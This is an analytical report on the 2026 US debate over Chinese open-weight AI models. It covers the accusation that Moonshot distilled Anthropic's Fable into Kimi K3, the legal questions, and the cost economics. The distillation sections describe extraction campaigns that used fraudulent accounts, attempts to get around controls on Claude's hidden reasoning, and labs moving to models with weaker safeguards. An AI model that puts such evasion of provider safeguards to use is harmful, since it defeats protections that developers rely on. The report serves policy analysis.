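
### The Axios report of 20 July

Axios reported on 20 July that K3 was reviving the efforts that officials had dropped in 2025: Entity List designations, a security advisory, supply-chain rules and conditions on hosting. The article did not specify which of the four measures officials had reopened. Tom's Hardware wrote that the measures "have been revived", which is more definite than Axios's wording.

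Axios opened with the possibility of a ban, but its sources expected less drastic measures. One person familiar with government discussions said the real approach was "slower and more durable", and listed procurement rules, threats of Entity List designation and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Another described a campaign to publicise possible backdoors and weak security, while the administration encouraged American developers to release more open models.

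This is plausible. Procurement rules set conditions for companies that sell to the government, and a contractor might drop Chinese models everywhere rather than prove that it had used none of them in its government work. Officials would not have to search private computers for files that anyone can copy. Many start-ups had built code and internal tools around particular Chinese models, so a sudden ban would have forced expensive rewrites. Kristy Loke, a fellow at MATS Research, contrasted the situation with the 2018 action against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, when the government was dealing with physical equipment.

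The weak point of the softer approach was the shortage of American replacements. Axios called powerful US alternatives "limited at best". SemiAnalysis lists scores of 88.3 for K3 and 56.4 for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. Each company reported its own result under its own conditions, but test conditions alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

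Axios attributed the momentum partly to national security hawks but named no official who favoured restrictions. A source close to the administration also said that leading AI labs or their allies had come forward every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, made a similar accusation publicly on 19 July, writing that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He had long opposed such restrictions. The Axios article contains no reply from the labs, so it does not establish what they had asked for.

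Axios cited anonymous sources for the administration's plans, and the White House and the Commerce Department did not comment. Later that week, a White House official dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation" and said that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. This is compatible with most of Axios' report, because procurement rules and public pressure are not a blanket ban.

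### The start-ups' letter of 22 July

Nearly 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, responded through a new group called the Little Tech Association. On 22 July the association wrote to Kratsios and Lutnick, copying Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Cairncross. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes the letter's central claim, that to stay ahead the United States needs both the best open-weight models of its own and "continued access for U.S. builders" to those that other countries have published.

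The association argued that cutting off foreign models would be a "tax on intelligence", as quoted in ITHome's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026). It said American start-ups would pay more and have fewer models to choose from, while their foreign competitors could still use them all, and that a ban would not stop the models from spreading elsewhere. Suhail Doshi, a member of the association and founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and the rest would have to pay Anthropic.

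Doshi's figure is a guess by someone with a stake in the outcome, but the cost argument is sound for companies that depend on the cheapest models. The argument is weaker for K3, which cost almost as much per task as Sol. The letter also cites a survey of Y Combinator founders in which nearly half the companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. The survey shows dependence on open models in general, including American ones.

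The association did not ask for unrestricted use. Sina's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026) reproduces the letter in Chinese translation, with five principles for federal policy:

- Developers should be free to publish weights unless the government can show that publication adds a substantial risk beyond that of hosted access, and that narrower safeguards would not deal with it.
- Americans should keep access to existing open models, with stronger safeguards for exceptional capabilities, very large hosted models, prohibited users and sensitive uses.
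- Agencies may set stricter rules for models from foreign adversaries in government, national security and critical infrastructure. Ordinary commercial use of public weights on American servers should not trigger those rules by itself.
- The government should act against model theft, credential fraud and large-scale unauthorised extraction, while protecting authorised training and legitimate research.
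- Every control should have a stated aim, a way to measure its effect and a date for review.

The start-ups had thus already accepted some of the procurement rules that Axios' sources expected. They objected to extending such rules to ordinary business, but a public pressure campaign could have had the same effect without creating a rule they could contest.

Chinese state media welcomed the letter. Tang's *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Sparks Alarm Among U.S. Firms* (2026), in Science and Technology Daily, argued that restrictions would strengthen the largest American AI companies and give them less reason to cut prices. People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) called the letter a "vote of confidence" in China's open-source AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Xi had presented China as the champion of openness in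 a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3's launch.

Beijing was also considering restrictions. About a week before the launch, Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. American start-ups could therefore lose access to future Chinese models even if Washington imposed no restrictions.

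## The White House's accusation of copying by distillation

While start-ups were defending their access to Chinese models, the administration accused the Chinese company Moonshot of theft. Officials alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3. They also said they supported open models and ordinary distillation, so they could use the accusation to act against Moonshot without restricting open weights in general.

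### What officials said

Bessent spoke first, on Fox Business on 21 July. According to MeriTalk, he said the administration supported open-source models but not the theft of intellectual property, and that it could sanction foreign companies that stole from American models to build their own. He added that "we are finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese models.

Kratsios named Moonshot the next day in a post on X, which CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* quotes at length. He wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, and that it had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also made a separate accusation about chips, saying the company had used Nvidia GB300 systems in Thailand. *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI’s growing ‘industrial distillation’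 problem* (Nusca, 2026) notes that US export controls prohibit the sale of those systems to Chinese companies.

In the same post, Kratsios said the United States strongly supported a competitive AI ecosystem that included open-weight models. He wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in that ecosystem by producing smaller, more efficient models, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology" was unacceptable.

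Bessent then wrote on X that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta warning about dangers*. He said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when Chinese companies' covert, industrial-scale distillation crossed into theft. Axios reported similar accusations from Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state.

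Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and said the model's capabilities came from original innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the statement in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

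Anthropic supported the White House's policy. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios and called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026). Her quoted reply adds no evidence about Fable or K3. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious, telling Bloomberg that it was too early to say whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's.

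### Ordinary and industrial-scale distillation

Axios inferred two categories of distillation from the officials' statements. Ordinary distillation is small in scale or authorised, and produces cheaper, specialised models. Industrial-scale distillation involves fraudulent accounts, evasive access or violations of an American company's terms. Anthropic's later *Threat intelligence report* (2026) similarly defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation. Neither definition sets a number of requests at which distillation becomes industrial-scale.

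Some cases of distillation can be judged without a numerical threshold, though others are harder to classify. A lab that distils its own large model into a small one has done nothing wrong, while a lab that runs thousands of accounts under false names knows that it is evading a ban.

Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. An American start-up would break those terms if it opened an account in its own name, paid its bills and trained a small rival model on a few thousand answers. That might be enough for the second category as Axios describes it, but the start-up would have done nothing covert or large-scale, so it would fall outside what Kratsios condemned. Kratsios's wording is the better test, because if any breach of terms counted as theft, an AI company could change what the government treats as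 theft by editing its own terms.

A start-up that buys a model's outputs may never have had an account with the model's developer. Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Anthropic treats this as part of illicit distillation. A buyer may not know how a vendor obtained its data, and the officials did not say whether ignorance would be a defence. They also did not say how they would treat a company that distils K3 from its downloaded weights, which may be learning from Claude indirectly without having deceived anyone.

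Web text is the hardest to police. People post chatbots' answers online, and a developer that collects web pages for training will pick up some of them. Its model can then learn from Claude's answers even if the developer never sends Claude a request. The officials' statements don't suggest that they would call this theft, and practically every developer, including American ones, would break a rule against it.

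These cases are easier to sort if the rule concerns how a company got the outputs rather than how it used them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made much the same argument in May 2026. According to a summary of his essay, bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), he objected to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it conflates a training technique that every lab uses with jailbreaking, identity spoofing and breaches of terms.

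### The evidence against Moonshot

CyberScoop noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew that Moonshot had distilled Fable. The public evidence, mostly from Anthropic, gives good reason to think that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs for training, but much less reason to think that Fable was an important source for K3.

#### Account records

AI companies can see who sends requests to their models, and patterns in those requests can expose a distillation campaign. One such pattern is tens of thousands of similar prompts, sent through hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at one narrow skill. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic said Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts, and that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior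 Moonshot staff.

Anthropic's September report attributed more than 23 million further exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026. It also alleged that Moonshot had forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, shown those customers Claude's answers as though Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

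This is the strongest kind of evidence available. Links to named staff are hard to explain innocently, and Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions. But Anthropic competes with Moonshot and has not released the underlying records for others to check. Account records also don't show what happened to the answers after they left Anthropic's servers. Some of the 23 million exchanges may have served customers without entering a training set.

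The records also suggest a different teacher model. Anthropic's account of the Moonshot campaign mentions neither Fable nor K3, and says that the vast majority of the relayed requests went to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full edition of the September report, says that only one illicit distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. That case is probably the one involving Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), another Chinese lab, because its case study describes attempts to distill Fable. The government may have had better information about Moonshot, but it did not publish any.

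#### The timeline

Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the start-up Snorkel AI, thought Moonshot had not had time to do what Kratsios alleged. He told TechCrunch that Fable had been public only since 1 July and that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks.

His date is slightly off. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says Fable 5 arrived in June. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, a post on a personal blog (ignacyr, 2026), says Moonshot counted 37 days between the two launches, which puts Fable's release on 9 June. However, the government's order took the model offline from 12 June until the end of the month, so customers could use it for only about 19 of the 37 days.

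Nineteen days is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch on Fable's answers, but it may be long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model on some of them. A large contribution from Fable is therefore very unlikely, but a small one is possible. The timeline is not evidence against the allegation that Moonshot had been distilling Opus for months.

#### Matching outputs

A student model can learn to call itself by its teacher's name. The same blog says that K3 identified itself as Claude 15 percent of the time, but does not describe the test. China-US Focus reports the same behaviour in an earlier Kimi model. This is weak evidence of distillation by itself, because a model can also learn to call itself Claude from conversations posted online.

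Anthropic's September report raises the possibility that Moonshot was passing some requests to Claude, in which case a tester who asked "Kimi" for its name may have been talking to Claude. Outsiders could not rule this out until they could run K3's weights on an independent machine. A close match with Claude on many unusual answers would then be better evidence than a name, although it still would not distinguish deliberate copying from training on the same web data.

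The watermarks Bessent mentioned could be stronger evidence, depending on what he meant. If a signal hidden in one model's text turns up in another's, the first model's developer can calculate how likely that is to happen by chance. But Bessent did not identify the watermarks or the models that carried them in his remark. He may have meant only that Chinese models sounded like American ones.

Some observers looked instead at K3's weaknesses. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, quotes early testers who found it surprisingly weak at computer security for a model that programs so well. Fable often refuses security tasks, so a model that learned from Fable might have a gap there. One of those testers also offered a more ordinary explanation, that open-weight models are generally behind in complex reasoning.

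### How much of K3 distillation could explain

In February, Anthropic said that the rapid progress of the Chinese labs it had accused of distillation depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In September, it reported that distillation in its own experiments had brought significant gains in areas such as coding, using fewer exchanges than the labs had collected.

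One of those experiments found that Claude's full reasoning was more useful for training another model than summaries of it. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic normally hides the full version from customers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent, which is 8.6 percentage points lower. The article does not give a score from before distillation, so the total gain is unclear.

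Lambert doubts that such gains explain K3. He argues that distillation has mattered less as Chinese models have approached the frontier and developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. If copying answers were enough, he says, other companies could easily catch up with K3 by training on its answers, but he does not expect that to happen.

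K3's design and test results support him up to a point. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the model as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-weight model Moonshot had released the year before. Moonshot could not have learned from another model's answers how to build or run something nearly 60 times larger. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that K3 generally beat Opus 4.8 in the benchmarks Moonshot published. A model that only imitates another will rarely surpass it, so if K3 was distilled mainly from Opus, Moonshot must have added a good deal through its own training or distilled other models too.

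Thezvi judged that distillation from Claude was "clearly part of the story" but nowhere near all of it, and attributed many of K3's gains to its size. He also noted that, on an unofficial estimate, K3 fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. This is evidence against a sudden leap from copying Fable, but not against distillation in general, which may have been raising the whole trend for years. He thought much of the distillation probably came from Fable, which is hard to reconcile with the dates. On the public evidence, Claude's outputs probably improved the later stages of K3's training, but most of the model's ability probably came from elsewhere.

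### The letter's passage on distillation

Two days after Kratsios's post, Nvidia's letter devoted a paragraph to distillation. It asked policymakers to be "careful not to conflate legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation", and described distillation as a widely used technique in a long tradition of building on existing technology. It conceded that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks rather than sweeping restrictions" on the technique.

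Kratsios and the signatories agreed that distillation is useful, that some companies abuse it, and that the government should deal with the abuse. The letter does not mention Moonshot or say whether the accusation was true. Sanctions on a single company for fraud could count as one of the targeted measures the signatories wanted, but the signatories did not endorse any sanctions.

Kratsios judged distillation by its scale, secrecy and intent, while the signatories judged it by whether it was lawful. A large, secretive campaign that broke no law would be unacceptable to Kratsios but would fall outside the letter's concession.

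The signatories' worry about conflation makes more sense as a reply to Congress than to Kratsios, who had just drawn the distinction. CyberScoop reported that two House committee chairmen had opened a joint investigation in April into both the alleged theft of American capabilities and the use of Chinese models in products that American developers rely on. A lawmaker who treats those as one problem could easily restrict companies that have not copied anything.

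### Copyright, contract and trade secrets

No single branch of American law clearly covers distillation, so the letter's word "unlawful" settles less than it seems to.

Copyright is the weakest basis for a claim. Claude's answers, like a model's weights, mostly lack a human author. Copyright also protects particular expression rather than ideas or methods, so a rival that learns how to debug software from Claude's answers does not infringe copyright merely by acquiring that skill. A copyright claim would also be awkward for Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries for training (Fortune, 2026). Critics brought this up when Anthropic complained of copying. Their point about consistency is fair, but it does not excuse the use of fake accounts.

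Contract law fits better, because Anthropic can argue that whoever opened the accounts accepted its terms and then broke them. That argument works much better against a customer with a known name and American assets than against a company in Beijing that used false identities. Anthropic would have to prove who was behind the accounts and then collect damages in China. A contract also generally binds only the parties to it, so a company that bought transcripts from a reseller may not be bound by Anthropic's terms.

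Trade-secret law may offer the most promising claim, at least for part of what Moonshot allegedly took. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, provided its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that someone acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully, for example through misrepresentation, but reverse engineering is lawful. Claude's ordinary answers are hard to call secret, since Anthropic sells them to anyone in a supported country. Claude's hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because Anthropic withholds it and the September report accuses Moonshot of getting around the company's controls to recover it.

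A court might also protect the answers when they are taken in bulk. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could amount to misappropriating the database behind them, even though anyone was free to look up a single quote. An AI company could argue that millions of answers similarly reveal what one answer does not. The comparison is imperfect, because the quotes came straight from the database, while a model trained on answers only approximates the model that produced them.

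Anthropic says that proxy services open accounts with stolen credit cards and stolen access keys, which would be illegal even if the answers were never used to train a model. It is less clear whether distillation itself is illegal, but the administration can put a company on the Entity List without first winning a case about it.

### Anthropic's defences by October

Anthropic had meanwhile been making distillation harder. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes clear that this figure refers to Claude's reasoning.

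In September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs of trying to copy its models by distillation. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over six times Moonshot's total. Wallstreetcn's account of the October report says Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. The company also restricted access to Claude's reasoning, used automated filters to catch attempts to extract it, and made repeated attempts more expensive.

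These defences required some developers to update their software. The filters also sometimes block legitimate requests, although Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1 percent. Since 24 September, customers have had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who would have paid for trillions of tokens, and acknowledged that this gives AI companies a reason to do nothing about distillation.

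The reduction is impressive if it holds, but Anthropic's figures include only the extraction it detects. Anyone with an account can also still get ordinary answers, and the company's own experiment suggests that a student model can do fairly well without the full reasoning.

Distillers can also switch to less protected models. According to the September report, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's security skills after Anthropic's safeguards hindered it. It turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Anthropic therefore urged other developers and hosting companies to build similar defences.

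## What the letter asked for and its economic arguments

Only one paragraph of the letter of 24 July concerns distillation. Most of the rest argues for open weights on economic grounds and leads to three requests. Nvidia and the other signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They added, more vaguely, that policymakers should look at how software built on AI models could spread the technology through the economy.

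The first two requests were uncontroversial. A year earlier, the administration had promised in its AI Action Plan to make it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power. The signatories named no agency, programme or sum of money, so it is hard to tell what they wanted beyond that plan. The third request mattered more, because the press had reported that week that officials were considering restrictions.

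### What the signatories left out

The signatories did not mention China, Moonshot, or any bill or executive order. They also did not say whether the open models they wanted left alone were American, foreign or both. Someone who wants American companies to publish more weights and someone who wants to keep building on Kimi K3 can both agree with the whole letter, but they want different policies. A ban on Chinese models would leave American developers free to publish theirs, while a licensing rule for American developers would not stop anyone from downloading K3.

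The signatories also did not explain when a restriction would stop being premature. They came closest in their passage on security, where they asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That test is awkward for the release of weights because the developer cannot recall a released model once someone has demonstrated the harm.

The start-ups that had written to Kratsios and Lutnick two days earlier were more precise. Their test was whether publishing a model's weights adds a substantial risk beyond that of hosted access, which an official could at least try to assess before a release.

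### The comparison with open-source software

The signatories began the letter with the programmers of the 1980s who shared their source code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, along with systems used by large technology companies and the US military. The signatories argued that the country faces "a similar choice" with AI.

The comparison is weakest on repair. Because source code is text, thousands of strangers can improve one program. Any of them can look for the lines that cause a fault, rewrite them and send the correction to the program's maintainers, who can read it before accepting it.

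K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and nobody can read through them to find the one that causes a mistake. A user can fine-tune the model, but this changes many weights at once and may alter its behaviour on unrelated tasks, so the user has to test the result to see what changed. People can also merge models, but they cannot check the result by reading its weights.

The signatories said that anyone can "inspect" open-weight models. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an essay by Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm that shares their position, concedes that weights do not reveal the data and methods behind them. In this respect, an open-weight model is more like a free program without its source code, although users can adapt it more easily. A model such as Olmo 3, whose developer also published the training data and code, is closer to open-source software.

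Leading AI models also cost far more than early open-source software, much of which volunteers could write on their own computers. Developing such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars before there is anything to share, and every answer then uses time on expensive chips.

The history of open-source software supports the claim that many businesses can gain from open weights, but it gives much less support to the idea that users together will repair a model as programmers repair code. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, looks back at the spread of open-source software in the 1990s and argues that a free substitute for one layer of a technology need not wipe out an industry's profits. It can increase demand and move profits towards infrastructure, support and distribution, though companies that sell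 only the free layer can lose heavily. Brookings calls the analogy imperfect but cites Linux and Android as open systems that became the basis of very profitable products.

### Wider access

The signatories argued that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". This is a reason to protect open models only if much of the work does not require the best model and open models can do that work for less than the alternatives.

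There is good evidence that much work does not need the best model. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". He said cheaper models could handle many routine tasks for up to 50 times less. Mozilla signed the letter, but spending data support the same conclusion. Fortune, citing the spending tracker Ramp, reported in August that Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic.

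Those customers, however, got a cheaper model without leaving a closed provider. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) lists July prices per million output tokens of $6 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.25 for Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1. The open-weight GLM-5.2 was slightly more expensive than Muse Spark, at $4.40. In Taboga's figures, a standard set of tests cost a total of $640 on xAI's closed Grok 4.5 and $712 on GLM-5.2. Comparing open models only with Fable therefore exaggerates their benefit, and a buyer should compare them with the cheapest closed model that is good enough.

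Large companies have nonetheless adopted open models. China AI Dispatch's *The Trade-Down* cites an IDC survey in which 47 percent of decision-makers at American firms with more than 1,000 employees had used a Chinese model for at least one purpose. Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to a model it had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. There is less evidence about the factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms that the signatories said would benefit. *Beyond the Binary* noted in February 2026 that few studies had yet examined open-weight models' effect on the economy.

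### How much cheaper open models were

Much of the press coverage compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) lists July prices per million output tokens of $0.87 for DeepSeek's model and $50 for Anthropic's. At those prices, a company that needed two billion output tokens, or about 1.5 billion words, would pay $1,740 for DeepSeek's model and $100,000 for Anthropic's, with input tokens extra.

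The table adds quality scores and costs per task. The figures for Fable 5 are from June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Artificial Analysis published those for the other models the day after K3's launch.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Two billion output tokens | Intelligence Index score | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | $50 | $100,000 | 60 | $3.25 |
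| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $30 | $60,000 | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $30,000 | 57 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $8,800 | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.87 | $1,740 | 44 | $0.04 |

Artificial Analysis's estimates of cost per task change as it revises its tests. They have ranged from $2.75 to $3.25 for Fable 5 and from $0.32 to $0.47 for GLM-5.2.

#### Tokens per task

DeepSeek's price per output token was about one fifty-seventh of Fable 5's, but its cost per task, which also depends on how many tokens each model uses, was about one eightieth. Part of the reason is that AI agents reread the same material many times, and the price gap was wider for input a model had recently processed. DeepSeek charged $0.0036 per million tokens for such input, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*. Anthropic charged $1 until September.

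K3's token prices were 70 percent below Fable 5's, but Taboga reports that a full run of the tests cost only 57 percent less. K3 wrote about 130 million output tokens during the run, roughly twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest of the six models he compared, at 33 tokens per second, compared with 73 for Fable 5.

#### Quality

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 16 points below Fable 5. How much that matters depends on what a failure costs, and Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, has a formula for it. If an attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$, and costs $F$ in staff time when it fails, the expected cost of a completed task is

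$$C = \frac{c}{p} + F\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The first term is there because the model needs $1/p$ attempts on average, and the second because $(1-p)/p$ of them fail.

Rolfes applied this only to closed models, but it works for DeepSeek too. His sample task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, which cost $1.20 on Fable 5 and just under 4 cents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro at July prices. At assumed success rates of 90 percent for Fable 5 and 75 percent for DeepSeek, a completed task costs $1.33 with Fable 5 and 5 cents with DeepSeek if failures cost nothing beyond the tokens. If each failure also costs $17, Rolfes's figure for about ten minutes of an employee's time, a completed task costs $3.22 with Fable 5 and $5.72 with DeepSeek. The two models cost the same when a failure costs about $5.80, or between three and four minutes of staff time.

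The example shows that a little human checking can cancel a fifty-fold difference in token prices. The success rates are assumed, as Rolfes's were, so Fable 5 was not necessarily the better buy. DeepSeek is clearly the better buy where software can check the answer automatically or a rough draft will do.

#### Self-hosting

The $0.87 price was for DeepSeek's own service, and using that service means sending data to a Chinese company. Tom's Hardware points out that a company running the model itself has to pay for chips, electricity, networking and maintenance, so running it in-house generally makes sense only with heavy, sustained use.

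*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimated how long the hardware for running a model in-house takes to pay for itself. A $2,000 graphics card running a small model did so within about three months. Kimi K2, K3's smaller predecessor, needed $240,000 of chips, which would take 69 months to pay for themselves compared with paying for GPT-5, and about nine months compared with the much more expensive Claude 4 Opus. The estimates leave out staff and maintenance costs, so the real periods would be longer.

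In that study, the machine running Kimi K2 produced about 507 million tokens a month during office hours. DeepSeek would have charged about $440 for that many output tokens in July 2026. A company might buy such a machine to protect its data or to replace an expensive closed model, but it would pay far more per token than DeepSeek charges.

#### Prices after July

The price gap has since narrowed. On 16 August DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's output price to $3.96 per million tokens at peak hours and $1.98 at other times (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The peak hours listed in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* fall in the American evening and night, so an American office would mostly pay the lower price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the model released in November. At $1.98 and $40, two billion output tokens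 cost $3,960 from DeepSeek and $80,000 from Anthropic, a ratio of about 20, down from 57.

#### Coinbase's saving

Brian Armstrong said that Coinbase had nearly halved its AI spending, and he credited several measures besides Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*, the company automatically chose a model for each request, told developers to send less unnecessary text, and raised the share of requests that reused recently processed input from 5 to 60 percent.

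The increase in the share of input that was reused, from 5 to 60 percent, could account for much of the saving. If reused input costs a tenth of the normal price, as it did with K3, that increase cuts the average price of input by about half, whichever model the company uses. Armstrong's figure is good evidence that a company can control its AI spending, but it does not show how much of the saving came from open weights.

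### More competition

The signatories argued that open weights create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers, as well as among model developers, and that this competition lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI.

This is clearly true of hosting. Anthropic sets the price of Fable because nobody can sell it without Anthropic's agreement. Many companies can sell access to an open-weight model, so the cost of renting chips limits what any of them can charge. Artificial Analysis listed nine hosts for the April version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including Microsoft Azure. When DeepSeek raised its own prices, customers could switch to another host for that version.

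It is less clear that open models restrain the leading closed labs. Anthropic cut Fable's price, but competition from OpenAI and Google may also explain the cut. Fortune reported that in July, while use of open models was growing, Anthropic's share of the business market in Ramp's data rose 1.1 percentage points to 43.5 percent and OpenAI's rose slightly to 39.7 percent. Ramp's economist found no reduction in spending on either company.

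Investors seem to have expected much the same. Between 15 and 17 July, around K3's launch, shares in the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35 and 17 percent, according to Taboga. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet listed, fell 1.8 and 5 percent. He warns that the futures may be thinly traded, and that company earnings and renewed escalation between the US and Iran also moved markets that week. The gap is still large, and he argues that this is because customers buy a service rather than a set of weights, and established companies have the computing capacity, contracts and other products to go with it. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it could not meet demand.

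*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This probably understates how much more a model would be used if only its price fell, because the study compared different models and the expensive ones are often better. The finding is therefore weak evidence that cheap models take little business from expensive ones. Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic has also grown a great deal since the study.

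The harder problem for the signatories is who profits from open weights. Taboga concludes that open weights redistribute profits within the AI industry rather than eliminating them, and K3 is a good example. Few companies have enough chips to serve it on a large scale. In August, Fortune cited a Reuters report that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30 percent of what they earned from K3. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a theoretical study, treats openness and price as separate for this reason. In its model, openness makes a system cheaper to adapt, while a licence fee reduces what a business keeps from each use. If all three companies hosted K3 and paid Moonshot, its customers would have more choice than Fable's, but the gains would still be some way from "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", as the signatories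 put it.

### Customer control

The third argument was that open weights protect customers from dependence on a single provider and let them keep what they build. The Fable 5 order of 12 June was a recent example of the risk of such dependence, and it would not have affected a company running a model on its own computers. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, while a company that hosts its own model sets its own retention policy.

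KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* links the order to a surge in the use of Chinese models, which reached 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double the level at the end of May. The order probably contributed, but GLM-5.2 came out in the same month and companies were already looking for cheaper models, so the order's share of the rise is unknown. Most of these customers still lacked full control because they were renting the models from hosts, which can also raise prices or shut down, though customers can usually find the same weights elsewhere.

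Companies that adapt a model gain more. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, used to customise closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In August it announced Harvey Tenet, which it had trained further from the weights of Moonshot's K3. By Harvey's own results, Tenet beat K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey would also keep the model if Moonshot shut down.

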